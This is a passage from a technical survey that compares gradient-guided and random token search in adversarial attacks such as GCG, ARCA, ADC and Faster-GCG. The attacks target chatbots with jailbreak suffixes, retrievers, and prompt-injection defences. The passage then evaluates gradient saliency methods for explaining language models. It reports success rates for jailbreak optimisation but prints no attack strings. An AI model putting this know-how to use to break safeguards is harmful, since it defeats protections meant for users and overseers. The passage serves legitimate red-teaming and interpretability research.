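A separate test on GPT-2 gives some indication of how much the gradient contributes. The loss on the original text was 3.92, and random tokens raised it by 4.60. With a shortlist of one, the method could only accept or reject the gradient's top-ranked token, and the loss rose by 4.99 to 8.91, an increase 8% larger than with random tokens. With a shortlist of 100, the loss reached 11.65. Most of the advantage over random tokens therefore appeared only when the method could test many candidates, though we can't tell how much of it depended on using the gradient to choose those candidates.

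The gradient may also have predicted only part of the effect. A strange token makes later tokens harder to predict, and is itself hard to predict. Both effects count if the experiment computed the loss on the altered text, as its definition suggests. The gradient with respect to the token's embedding captures only the first, because it treats the tokens the model has to predict as fixed. Even a randomly chosen token would be hard to predict, which could explain some of the small difference between 8.91 and 8.52.

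### Guided and random search with the same number of tests

Su and colleagues ran the comparison missing above, between gradient-guided and random search. Their guided search picks a random position, tests the 150 tokens that the gradient ranks highest there, and makes the best swap if it improves the passage. The random search differs only in testing 150 randomly chosen tokens instead.

With a retriever called ANCE and a set of real Google queries, 2,000 steps of guided search put the edited passage among the top 20 results for 65.7% of new queries. Random search did so for 31.0%. The gap varied a lot between retrievers. For Contriever, an easier target, the success rates were 91.1% and 80.2%. For one of the hardest targets, they were nearly the same, at 2.0% and 1.7%.

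In another comparison, random search needed 900 candidates per step to match a gradient-guided search with 30. Su and colleagues conclude that random search is 30 times slower. This figure leaves out the time needed to compute the gradient, but even if that doubled the guided search's time per step, it would still be 15 times faster.

This is the strongest evidence that gradients find good tokens, but it may not apply to chatbots. The retrievers include models built on BERT, an older and smaller transformer, and Janiak and colleagues found that activations behaved more linearly in smaller models. The loss is also an average of dot products, without the softmax that a chatbot uses to turn its outputs into probabilities.

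For chatbots, Wang and colleagues compared GCG with random search on 200 harmful requests. A separate model judged whether the chatbot had complied. On Mistral and Vicuna, both searches succeeded at least 98.5% of the time within 500 steps, so those models say little about the gradient. The other two were harder to attack:

| Search | Llama-3 8B | Llama-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Guided, 500 steps | 44.5% | 53.5% |
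| Random, 500 steps | 33.5% | 28.0% |
| Guided, 1,000 steps | 59.0% | 63.5% |
| Random, 1,000 steps | 47.0% | 37.5% |

With equal numbers of steps, the guided search succeeded clearly more often on both models. But each guided step took 85% longer, so 500 guided steps took as long as 925 random ones. The closest available comparison is 500 guided steps against 1,000 random steps, which slightly favours random search. On Llama-3, the guided search succeeded on 44.5% of requests and random search on 47.0%, a difference of five requests out of 200, so the two were about equally good. On Llama-2, the guided search succeeded on 53.5% and random search on 37.5%, a difference of 32 requests. Small differences are weak evidence here, because an appendix gives 69.5% rather than 63.5% for what seems to be the same guided search on Llama-2 at 1,000 steps.

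The gradient helped more on Llama-2 than on Llama-3, even though Llama-3 had the highest overlap score of the four models. This is another reason to doubt that overlap across the whole vocabulary predicts how well a search will do.

The 85% overhead is also surprisingly high. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* says the exact tests take by far the most computation. A forward and a backward pass together take about as much arithmetic as three forward passes, so they should add less than 1% to the arithmetic for 512 tests. The overhead will be larger in practice because a graphics processor handles tests more efficiently in big batches. Wang and colleagues may also have tested fewer candidates per step or used slower code. With a more efficient implementation, a fair comparison would be closer to one with equal numbers of steps, in which the guided search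 led by 11 points on Llama-3 and 25.5 points on Llama-2.

### A comparison that found almost no benefit

Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) got a much less favourable result in *May I have your Attention?*. They were studying defences that train a model to ignore instructions hidden in the documents it reads, and wanted to know why GCG did so badly against one of them. Improved versions of GCG still rely on the same gradient, so the researchers tested whether that gradient was useful.

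Pandya and colleagues ran a guided and a random search on 50 examples, each with a 20-token string to change. Both searches started from the same random string and ran for 500 steps with 512 exact tests per step. The guided search drew its candidates from the 256 tokens the gradient ranked highest at each position, and the random search drew them from 256 random tokens per position. For each example, the researchers subtracted the random search's lowest loss from the guided search's lowest loss, so a negative difference means the gradient helped. They repeated this with up to five starting strings per example and averaged the differences.

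With one run per example, the mean difference was 0.7, slightly in favour of random search, with a standard deviation of 8.4 between examples. Averaging more runs per example moved the mean to −0.1 and then −0.2, and reduced the standard deviation to 3.5 and then 2.5. So on a single run, either search could win by a wide margin, mostly by luck.

Pandya and colleagues have shown that the gradient gave no large, consistent advantage in this setting, but fifty examples are not enough to rule out a modest, useful one. With a standard deviation of 2.5, the 95% confidence interval around the mean difference of −0.2 runs from about −0.9 to +0.5. Because the loss is a negative logarithm, a difference of −0.9 would make the target text about two and a half times as probable.

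### Why the results differ

One likely cause is that the teams used different random searches for comparison. Pandya and colleagues tested random tokens across all 20 positions, as GCG does. Wang and colleagues describe a random search that fixes one position and tries random tokens only there. If their code follows that description, their random search lacked both the gradient and the ability to compare positions. AutoPrompt, which has the same restriction, did far worse than GCG, so some of the benefit that Wang and colleagues attribute to the gradient on Llama-2 may come from testing several positions at once. This objection doesn't apply to Su and colleagues, whose guided and random searches both work on one position at a time.

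The teams also used measures that can disagree. Wang and colleagues counted successes, while Pandya and colleagues averaged losses. Suppose gradient guidance lowers the loss by 0.5 on 40 examples and raises it by 2 on the other ten. The average difference is zero, but the guided search would succeed much more often if many of the 40 were just short of success and the ten would have failed anyway. The differences in Pandya and colleagues' data are so scattered that a few extreme examples could easily hide a benefit of this kind.

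The model may also matter. Pandya and colleagues don't name the one they used for this comparison, but their setup copies the evaluation of the defences they were studying, so it may be a model that has learned to ignore text in a certain place. Such a model may give that text very little attention. Its attention weights could then be saturated, and the gradient would be a poor guide to tokens that might restore the attention. This is speculation, since nobody has measured saturation in these models. Pandya and colleagues suggest more generally that the usual loss, the improbability of the target text, is poorly suited to gradient-based optimisation. They had more success with a loss based on attention, which is one reason not to take a failed GCG attack as proof that a defence works.

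Luck is a weaker explanation for the results on Llama-2. Single runs of GCG are noisy. When Cardoso and colleagues ran it three times from the same starting prompt, the final activations typically differed by 20% of the strongest activation in a large collection of text. But at 500 steps, the guided search of Wang and colleagues succeeded on 51 more requests out of 200 than random search did, which is too large a gap to attribute to chance. The obvious next experiment is to repeat their comparison on Llama-2 with a random search that tests all 20 positions. If the gap stayed as large, the gradient would account for most of it.

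## Search methods that correct or replace the token gradient

If errors in the gradient limit a search, correcting them should help it find better tokens. Many variants of GCG try this and report higher success rates. But a new variant often also changes the loss, the number of candidates tested exactly or the starting string, and any of these could explain the improvement. The best evidence about the gradient comes from ablations, in which researchers add or remove one change and keep the rest of the search the same.

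### Separating direction from distance

Write $d$ for the step from the current token's embedding to a candidate's. The first-order estimate is a dot product, which we can also write as

$$g^\top d = \|g\|\,\|d\|\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradient and the step. All candidates at a position share the same gradient, so their ranking depends on both the direction and the length of the step. A token can rank highly just because it is far away, which is where the estimate is least accurate. In the toy example, token A lay exactly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, but B ranked higher because it was 3.6 times as far away.

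Faster-GCG, the variant that Li and colleagues developed, adds a penalty for distance to each token's score:

$$\hat G_b = G_b + \lambda\,\|e_b - e_a\|.$$

Lower scores are better, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the toy example, any $\lambda$ above about 0.77 puts A first. The error bound given earlier grows with the square of the distance, so a penalty of $\tfrac12 M\|d\|^2$ would match it more closely. Minimizing the score with that penalty is the same as moving from the current embedding by $-g/M$ and choosing the token nearest to that point.

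To test whether the penalty improves the ranking, Li and colleagues ran a search on a one-token string. Every ten steps, they measured the exact loss of the 64 tokens with the best gradient scores. The correlation between the gradient's ranking and the true ranking was 0.044 without the penalty and 0.285 with it. The test included only ten rankings. It also covered only the shortlisted tokens, so it doesn't show how well the gradient picked them from the vocabulary.

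Faster-GCG makes two other changes. It skips strings that it has already tested, and it draws the higher-ranked tokens on the shortlist more often, where GCG draws them all equally often. The ablation on Llama-2-7B used 64 exact tests per step:

| Skips repeats | Sampling from the shortlist | Loss | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Uniform (plain GCG) | 0.350 | 58.2% |
| Yes | Uniform | 0.309 | 63.9% |
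| Yes | Favours the best gradient scores | 0.347 | 59.2% |
| Yes | Favours the best penalised scores | 0.268 | 66.0% |
| No | Favours the best penalised scores | 0.563 | 42.2% |

Li and colleagues list the second row as including the penalty. But in the published algorithm, the penalty only reorders a shortlist that the raw gradient has already chosen, so it can't affect uniform sampling. If their code follows the algorithm, the improvement from the first row to the second comes entirely from skipping repeats. Favouring the tokens with the best raw gradient scores then made the search worse, as one might expect, since that ranking has almost no correlation with the truth. The penalised ranking did beat uniform sampling.

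The last row shows that a better ranking can also make the search worse. A search that favours the same few tokens keeps returning to strings it has already tried, and it did much worse than plain GCG when it kept no record of them. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), which looked for the responses that reward models score highest and lowest, found Faster-GCG's changes especially important for strings of two to five tokens, where plain GCG tends to loop.

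Testing more candidates exactly can make up for a poor ranking. With 512 tests per step instead of 64, plain GCG reached a loss of 0.247 and Faster-GCG 0.244, so Faster-GCG's advantage almost disappeared. With 64 tests, Faster-GCG succeeded about as often as plain GCG did with 512, so it mainly saves computation.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, treat the same problem differently. Their search first ranks tokens by direction alone, using the cosine

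$$C_b = \frac{-g^\top d}{\|g\|\,\|d\|},$$

and keeps the best-aligned ones. In the toy example, A scores 1 and B scores 0.83. Among the tokens it keeps, the search then favours those with the largest predicted fall in loss, $-g^\top d$. This second stage rewards distance again, so the method helps only if well-aligned long steps are safer than badly aligned ones.

In the ablation, changing only the ranking raised success from 55% to 65% and cut the average number of steps from 687 to 620. A new loss that penalises refusals then raised success to 100% and cut the average to 261 steps. The success rates are all multiples of 5%, which is consistent with a test of 20 requests. That would mean the better ranking succeeded on two more requests.

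The starting string can matter more than the ranking. On Llama-2, I-GCG succeeded on every request when it started from a string already optimised for an easier request. With a fixed starting string, I-GCG succeeded on 68% of requests and TAO-Attack on 92%. When Li and colleagues ran the complete TAO-Attack on five models with 64 tests per step, its average success rate was 66.7%, barely above plain GCG's 65.8%. TAO-Attack did eleven points better than GCG on Llama-2 but eight points worse on Llama-3.1.

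### Averaging gradients from several tokens

Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, built a search called ARCA that samples the gradient at several tokens instead of only the current one. At the position it wants to change, ARCA puts in $k$ random tokens one at a time and computes the gradient with each in place. If $g_j$ is the gradient with the $j$-th random token there, the score of candidate $b$ is

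$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} e_b^\top g_j.$$

Like AutoPrompt, ARCA then tests the top-ranked candidates exactly and keeps the best.

In the toy example, the gradient is (−1, 0) at both the current token and A, but (−1, 8) at B. The average of the three is (−1, 2.67), which gives A a score of −1 and B a score of +2.33. A now ranks first, and the estimate for B has the right sign, though it is well below the exact +5. Averaging worked because one of the sampled tokens, B, lay in the steep region that the gradient at the current token did not reflect.

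Jones and colleagues tested ARCA by looking for prompts that make a model produce a given short output. With the output fixed, ARCA and AutoPrompt differ only in the averaging. For three-token outputs from GPT-2, ARCA succeeded 58% of the time and AutoPrompt 29%, counting only outputs that at least one of the tested methods could produce. The gap was smaller for names of US senators, where ARCA succeeded 72% of the time and AutoPrompt 58% on GPT-2, and 58% and 50% on the larger GPT-J.

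These gains may come from a more accurate estimate, but they may also come from randomness. If AutoPrompt returns to an unchanged string, it computes the same shortlist again. ARCA's random tokens give it a new shortlist each time, so it can test candidates that AutoPrompt would never reach. ARCA also computes several gradients per step, while AutoPrompt computes one. Giving AutoPrompt a partly random shortlist would show how much of the gain comes from variety alone.

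ARCA also corrects an error that averaging cannot fix. The error arises when an auditor searches for the output as well as the prompt, for example to find any toxic output that follows a harmless prompt. The gradient for an output token leaves out the probability of the token itself, and for the last output token the model's probabilities contribute nothing to the gradient. ARCA gets the missing probabilities from a forward pass, which computes them exactly for the whole vocabulary. ARCA regularly found harmless prompts with toxic outputs, while AutoPrompt never did.

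### Mixing tokens and then choosing one

A continuous relaxation avoids long steps for most of the search. Each position holds a weighted mixture of tokens, with weights that add up to 1, and the model receives the weighted average of their embeddings. The search can change the weights by tiny amounts, so the gradient predicts the effect of each step well. But the result has to be text, so the search must eventually take a long step by replacing every mixture with a single token, usually the one with the largest weight.

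The jump from a mixture to a single token can undo all the progress. In an example with the same toy loss, $-x + 2y^2$, the current token is at (0, 0) and two new tokens are at (2, 2) and (2, −2). An equal mixture of the new tokens lies at (2, 0), where the loss is −2, the lowest any mixture can reach. Either new token alone has a loss of +6, which is worse than the current token's loss of 0.

In tests by Jones and colleagues, an early relaxation method called GBDA succeeded only 4% of the time on three-token outputs, compared with 29% for AutoPrompt.

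Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, also found that the loss rises sharply when a search replaces finished mixtures with single tokens. Their method, ADC, narrows the mixtures gradually instead. It allows many tokens per mixture at first and fewer as the model gets more of the target text right. They compared this with mixtures of a fixed size:

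| Tokens allowed in each mixture | Success on Vicuna-7B | Success on Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 63.1% | 29.0% |
| Always 2 | 98.8% | 62.3% |
| Always 3 | 98.5% | 0.0% |
| Narrows during the search | 99.8% | 96.2% |

On Llama-2, mixtures of three tokens never turned into a working string, presumably because the final jump from mixture to string changed too much. Searching with one token at a time avoids that jump but loses the small steps that make the gradient useful.

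ADC also depends heavily on momentum, which combines each gradient with those from earlier steps. Without momentum, success on Llama-2 fell from 96.2% to 4.0%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the gradient at any one point isn't very helpful once the mixtures are narrow. ARCA also worked better when it combined gradients from several points than when it relied on one.

ADC succeeded on Llama-2 96.2% of the time, compared with 53.8% for GCG, and used slightly less computation. Part of this gain may come from having more chances at a lucky starting point, because ADC runs many in parallel and stops as soon as one succeeds. On the stricter task of making Llama-2 output an exact string, ADC succeeded 32.6% of the time and GCG 41.3%. A hybrid that started with ADC and passed its best string to GCG reached 75.4% with two-thirds of GCG's computation. This seems to be because ADC's relaxation is good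 at finding a promising string, which GCG's exact tests are better at finishing.

### Screening candidates with a smaller model

*Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) keeps GCG's gradient shortlist but adds a second filter. A small draft model, usually GPT-2, computes the loss for all 512 candidates. The search then tests 32 random candidates and those with the lowest draft-model loss on the model under attack, and keeps the best. The more closely the two models agree on the random candidates, the fewer low-loss candidates the search tests.

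On Llama-2, this raised success from 69% to 81% and cut the time per step from 9.2 to 2.6 seconds. The higher success rate is surprising, because the search now made only about 70 exact tests per step instead of 512. One possible explanation is that GPT-2 is good at predicting which candidates will work on Llama-2, but the reported agreement scores cast doubt on this. Zhao and colleagues define agreement as

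$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{3\sum_i d_i^2}{k(k^2-1)},$$

where $k$ is the number of random candidates and $d_i$ is the difference between the two models' ranks for candidate $i$. This formula gives 1 for identical rankings, 0 for reversed ones and 0.5 for unrelated ones. GPT-2 scored 0.45 on average, and the mean over the seven draft models they tried was 0.49. If they used the formula as printed, the draft models' rankings were about as good as random. The standard formula for rank correlation has a 6 in place of the 3, and on that scale 0.45 would be moderate agreement.

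On either scale, better agreement didn't lead to more success. The draft model with the lowest agreement, 0.35, had the highest success rate, 91%, and the one with the highest agreement, 0.61, had the lowest, 57%. This may be partly because low agreement makes the search run exact tests on more candidates, about 42 favourites with the first model and 25 with the second.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the higher success rate to added randomness, which may stop the search from settling too early. Another of their results shows that most of GCG's exact tests contribute little. When the search tested only GPT-2's top four or so candidates, nearly all its exact tests were on the random candidates. It still succeeded on 60% of requests, compared with 66% for GCG with all 512 tests.

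The improvement over GCG did not hold up when Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama-2. With 512 candidates per step, probe sampling succeeded on 56.8% of requests and GCG on 65.5%. Zhao and colleagues had counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success, while Li and colleagues had other models judge how harmful each response was. But probe sampling also had a higher loss, at 0.421 against 0.247 for GCG, and the loss doesn't depend on how responses are scored.

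### Predicting the gradient

How accurate does the gradient have to be if the search tests its shortlist exactly? *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* offers a partial answer. Its predictor is a linear function of the activations at one of the model's middle layers, fitted to gradients recorded during earlier GCG runs. The rest of GCG stays the same. On a standard set of 320 harmful requests, success rates were:

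| Model | Exact gradient | Predicted gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.4% | 50.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 17.2% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.0% | 4.4% |

The differences are well within the margin of error, so replacing the gradient with a prediction did not detectably worsen the results. On a second set of 100 requests, the predicted gradient did as well as the actual gradient or better on all three models.

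The predictions are probably quite inaccurate. The paper measured their accuracy only for a different kind of attack, which changes the embeddings directly and doesn't have to produce text. On Qwen2.5-3B, the cosine between the predicted and exact gradients was 0.33 to 0.43, and 59% to 65% of the coordinates had the right sign, where guessing would get 50%. These attacks follow the gradient without testing alternatives, and the errors did make them less successful. Over ten steps on Qwen2.5-3B, they succeeded 72.1% of the time with exact gradients and 18.7% with predicted ones.

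The contrast suggests that exact tests can compensate for large errors in the shortlist, although the predictor for token attacks may have been more accurate than the one for embedding attacks. The experiment doesn't show whether the predicted gradient helped, because it didn't include a search that tests a random shortlist. Its random baseline was a random string with no search.

### Comparisons at equal compute

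Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, included such a search in a comparison of 14 methods on four chatbots with 8 to 26 billion parameters. Every run had the same limit on arithmetic, roughly the amount in one original GCG run. For each of 15 harmful requests and three random seeds, they ranked the methods by the lowest loss they reached. These were among the best:

| Method | Difference from GCG | Mean rank |
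|---|---|---|
| PAL | Samples candidates slightly differently | about 3 |
| MAC | Adds momentum to the gradient | about 3.5 |
| GCG | None | about 4.5 |
| RAL | PAL with random numbers in place of the gradient | about 5 |

A difference of more than 1.48 in mean rank is statistically significant. PAL ranks about two places better than RAL, which uses the same sampling but no gradient, so the gradient does help. RAL is not significantly worse than GCG, but that comparison doesn't isolate the gradient's effect because RAL also has PAL's better sampling. The small change in sampling that separates PAL from GCG improved the mean rank by about one and a half places, nearly as much as the gradient did. Momentum improved it by about one place, too little to rule out chance.

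HotFlip, which in its original form follows the gradient's ranking without exact tests, came last by a significant margin. GBDA and another relaxation method, PEZ, also did poorly, though both are older than ADC and neither narrows its mixtures gradually. Ben-Tov and Sharif repeated the comparison on four embedding models used for document retrieval and found a similar overall order.

Mean ranks don't show how much lower the loss was, so the gradient's two-place advantage could be a large improvement or a small one. Methods that do the same amount of arithmetic can also take different amounts of time. For example, replacing the backward pass with a prediction let GCG process 1.5 to 3 times as many requests per second. If the backward pass is as slow in other implementations, RAL would compare more favourably at equal running time.

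## Gradient saliency scores for input tokens

People who use gradients to explain an output compute a saliency score for each token, a number meant to show how much the token mattered, and often display the scores as shading over the text. They rarely check the gradients with forward passes, although a search does this for its shortlist. Any error in the gradient therefore becomes an error in the explanation.

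### Four scores and the edits they could predict

Let $f$ be the output to explain, such as the log-probability of the next token, and let $g_i$ be its gradient with respect to $e_i$, the embedding of token $i$. The simplest score is the gradient norm,

$$s_i = \lVert g_i \rVert.$$

Liu and colleagues prove that this saliency score is the largest change in the output, per unit of length, that a tiny nudge to the embedding could cause. The score has no sign, and the direction that causes the largest change may not lead towards any token.

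A second score, gradient times input, is the dot product

$$s_i = g_i^\top e_i.$$

This score is the token-swap formula with the zero vector in place of the new token's embedding and the sign reversed. It estimates how much $f$ would fall if the original token's embedding were set to zero. Many tools discard the sign and rescale the scores to sum to 1.

SmoothGrad adds random noise $\varepsilon^{(k)}$ to all the embeddings, computes the gradient, and averages over $n$ noisy copies:

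$$\bar g_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla_{e_i} f\big(e + \varepsilon^{(k)}\big).$$

The average can replace $g_i$ in either score above. It approximates the gradient of a blurred version of $f$, so it still describes the effect of a tiny change to the input, but it smooths out bumps in $f$ that are much narrower than the noise.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $e'$ to the real one:

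$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (e_i - e'_i)^\top \int_0^1 \nabla_{e_i} f\big(e' + \alpha(e - e')\big)\, d\alpha.$$

The edit behind this score moves every token in the text to the baseline at once.

None of these edits is a real deletion or replacement. Deleting a token shifts all later tokens one position earlier, which the gradient with respect to an embedding doesn't account for. Replacing a token changes its embedding to another token's, and the zero vector is normally not the embedding of any token.

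The zero vector is also an arbitrary reference point. Suppose a developer adds the same vector $c$ to every token embedding and changes the first layer to subtract it. The model's outputs on every text stay the same, as do the gradients and the estimates for token swaps, but every gradient-times-input score changes by $g_i^\top c$.

### What completeness guarantees

Integrated gradients can detect effects that the plain gradient misses because of saturation. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, a function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so gradient times input is also 0. Integrated gradients averages the slope along the path from a baseline of 0 to 2. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is ½. Multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the exact change in the function.

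This works in general. The scores always add up to the difference between the output on the real input and the output at the baseline:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = f(e) - f(e').$$

Developers can use this property, called completeness, to check their approximation of the integral, which usually takes between 20 and 300 gradient evaluations. If the scores don't add up to the measured difference, they need more evaluations.

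But completeness only constrains the total. Another example from the same paper has two inputs, $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, and an output equal to the smaller of them. With a baseline of zero for both, the scores are:

| Input | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | Exact fall if only this input goes to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2 = 3$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The second input gets a score of zero, although setting it to zero would reduce the output to zero. A method from economics, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could change, gives each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective. Setting either input to zero lowers the output by 1, and so does setting both to zero. The scores of a complete method must add up to 1, so they can't match both individual effects, which add up to 2.

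They also prove that integrated gradients is the only method that integrates the gradient along a single path and always gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs with equal values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such proofs fix the class of methods in advance, so they don't show that integrated gradients is the right way to explain a model.

### Baselines and paths for text

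For images, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the baseline, because a classifier normally detects nothing in it. For text, they suggest zero vectors, but a language model may produce any output for these. The token scores add up to the model's output for the input minus its output for the baseline, so the choice of baseline can change them. Suppose a one-word review, "good", has a positive score of 0.7. If the zero vector scores 0.5, "good" gets +0.2. If another baseline scores 0.8, "good" gets −0.1 and appears to count against the positive verdict.

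*Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) proposes the mask token as a baseline, where the model has one. Models such as BERT are trained with this token in place of hidden words, so it is a more natural stand-in for a missing word. The method also varies one word at a time and leaves the others at their real values. By completeness, a word's total score then equals the exact effect of replacing it with the baseline. One forward pass on the masked text would give the same number without any gradients.

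Other variants change the path to avoid points far from any token, where the gradient may be misleading. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) picks points close to real words while keeping each coordinate moving steadily from the baseline to the input. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) starts from evenly spaced points on the straight line and shifts them towards nearby words.

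If only one token differs from the baseline, every path gives that token the same total score, apart from numerical error. A better path can therefore only improve how the method divides the score among tokens that interact.

### Removing the highest-scored tokens

Researchers usually test saliency scores by editing the input text and measuring how the output changes. If the scores are good, deleting, masking or replacing the highest-scored tokens should change the output substantially, and keeping only those tokens should preserve it.

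Liu and colleagues used the first version on six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The models had to predict the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) or translate from German to English. The experiment set the top 5%, 10% and 20% of token embeddings to zero and summarised the fall in the correct token's log-probability, where larger is better:

| Score | LAMBADA, range over six models | Translation, range over six models |
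|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.23–0.42 | 0.18–0.41 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69–1.71 | 0.61–1.36 |
| Gradient times input | 1.12–1.72 | 0.77–1.36 |
| Gradient norm | 1.16–1.78 | 0.78–1.30 |

In all 12 combinations of model and task, removing the tokens with the largest gradient norms did more than three times as much damage as removing random ones. This is good evidence that gradients can find important tokens.

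The results are weaker evidence that gradient saliency scores predict the effect of an edit. Gradient times input estimates the effect of setting an embedding to zero, yet it beat the gradient norm in only six of the 12 cases. The gradient seems useful here as a general sign of sensitivity. Integrated gradients, which used 20 gradient evaluations, beat gradient times input in only three cases.

### Unnatural inputs and random comparisons

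Sundararajan and colleagues objected to tests that remove words in 2017. A text with missing words may be unlike anything in the training data, so the output could change because the input is strange rather than because the missing words mattered.

One reply is to compare each score with random choices of the same size, since random deletions also make strange texts. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, did this with the second version of the test. They kept the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, removed the rest, and measured how much of the original prediction survived:

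$$\text{retention} = \frac{s(\text{kept tokens}) - s(\text{empty})}{s(\text{full text}) - s(\text{empty})}.$$

In their example, "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" has a positive score of 0.78 and an empty review has 0.50. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the score is 0.72. Retention is the share of the increase over the empty review that remains, here 0.22/0.28, or 0.79. They then repeated the measurement with 50 random sets of tokens. The explanation beat 92% of them, which is its win rate. A useless explanation should beat about half.

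They tested seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 500 examples per task. When they deleted the other tokens, the win rates for gradient scores were:

| Task | Lowest | Highest | Models below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (SST-2) | 40.5% | 56.0% | 5 of 7 |
| Long film reviews (IMDb) | 42.6% | 91.4% | 2 of 7 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI) | 29.5% | 97.2% | 2 of 7 |
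| News topics (AG News) | 39.1% | 60.7% | 5 of 7 |

Gradients did worse than chance in 14 of 28 cases, compared with four of 28 for scores based on attention weights. Six of the 14 were within five points of 50%, so it is fairer to describe those six as no better than chance. The published formula also counts ties as losses, which slightly lowers the chance rate for very short texts, where a random set may contain the same tokens.

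On several short reviews, Llama-3.1-8B's gradients ranked "a" first and missed words such as "gorgeous", and the win rate was 0%. A possible cause is that language models often attend heavily to the earliest tokens, whatever they are. Liu and colleagues attribute inflated gradient scores at the start of some of their own inputs to this. Basu and Chakraborty don't specify which gradient score they used, so their results may not apply equally to the gradient norm and to gradient times input.

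The results also depend on the editing operation. Basu and Chakraborty's second operation replaces the unwanted tokens with tokens from other examples, after filtering out words that give away the answer. For Llama-3.2-3B on e-SNLI, switching to this operation cut the win rate of attention scores from 86.4% to 42.6%, while the gradient's win rate fell only from 83.7% to 83.4%. But for GPT-2 on short reviews, replacing tokens with an "unknown" token instead of deleting them cut the gradient's win rate from 52.8% to 22.0%.

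Changing the wording of the prompt had an even larger effect. With three different prompts for e-SNLI, the gradient's win rates on GPT-2 were 14.7%, 24.0% and 68.6%. GPT-2 answered only 31% to 34% of these questions correctly, about the same as guessing, so the variation may be due more to the model than to the gradient.

Integrated gradients was no more consistent than the plain gradient. On BERT, it kept more of the prediction than the plain gradient did for short reviews (0.49 against 0.39) but much less for long ones (0.15 against 0.52).

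Comparisons with random removals matter because removing almost anything can change an output. Basu and Chakraborty show this with steps of written reasoning instead of tokens. In 53 of 120 cases, the raw change and the comparison with random steps led to different verdicts. In 49 of those, the raw change looked convincing but the chosen steps did not clearly beat random ones. People also can't judge a score by whether it highlights sensible words, since agreement with human choices had almost no correlation with the win rate for three models on e-SNLI.

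Another way to answer the objection is to fine-tune the model on edited texts, so that they are no longer unlike its training data. Basu and Chakraborty reject this for audits because it would test a different model from the one in use.

One likely reason gradients did so much better in the experiment by Liu and colleagues is that the edits were smaller. They removed at most 20% of the tokens, whereas Basu and Chakraborty removed 80%, and a gradient on the full text is a worse guide to the effect of such a large change. The tasks also differ. Translating a word often depends on one or two earlier tokens, while sentiment can be spread over a whole review.

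### Keeping the same amount of text

A method can also look better because its edited inputs keep more information. This can happen in tests that keep each token's embedding with a probability equal to the token's score and otherwise set it to zero, because a method that gives higher scores keeps more of the text.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) compared random scores with standard gradient methods on IMDb reviews, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Random scores kept 80 words on average, while the gradient methods kept 18 to 21. On the usual measure of how well the kept words preserve the output, random scores got 0.132 and the gradient methods got 0.086 to 0.089. Random scores scored higher largely because they kept about four times as many words.

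Their solution is to raise all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average score equals a fixed target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi.$$

For example, scores of 0.64, 0.25 and 0.01 keep 0.9 tokens on average. Taking square roots ($\alpha = ½$) gives 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, which keep 1.4 tokens on average and preserve the order. Huang and Chan repeat the test with targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and compute the area under the curve. Rescaling loses the method's estimate of how many tokens matter, but the scale of a gradient score depends mostly on how a tool normalises it.

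They compared the methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, with three classification tasks and two writing tasks. When the test kept the high-scoring tokens, all the gradient methods beat random scores on every task and both models. When it removed those tokens, the results were much weaker. On short film reviews, random scores did more damage than the standard gradient methods on both models:

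| Score | Damage on one model | Damage on the other |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.312 | 0.466 |
| Gradient norm | 0.290 | 0.374 |
| Gradient times input | 0.303 | 0.384 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.304 | 0.435 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.315 | 0.431 |

Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, multiplies the information that attention copies from each token by the gradient of the output with respect to that information, then discards negative values. It did the most damage on average across the five tasks, but on short reviews it only narrowly beat random scores on one model and did worse than them on the other.

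Most methods beat random scores only when the target was above about one half. Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because the models need a lot of context or because the methods put the top few tokens in the wrong order. Fixing the amount of text also doesn't answer the earlier objection, because a sentence with some embeddings set to zero is still an unnatural input.

### Adding curvature or measuring replacements exactly

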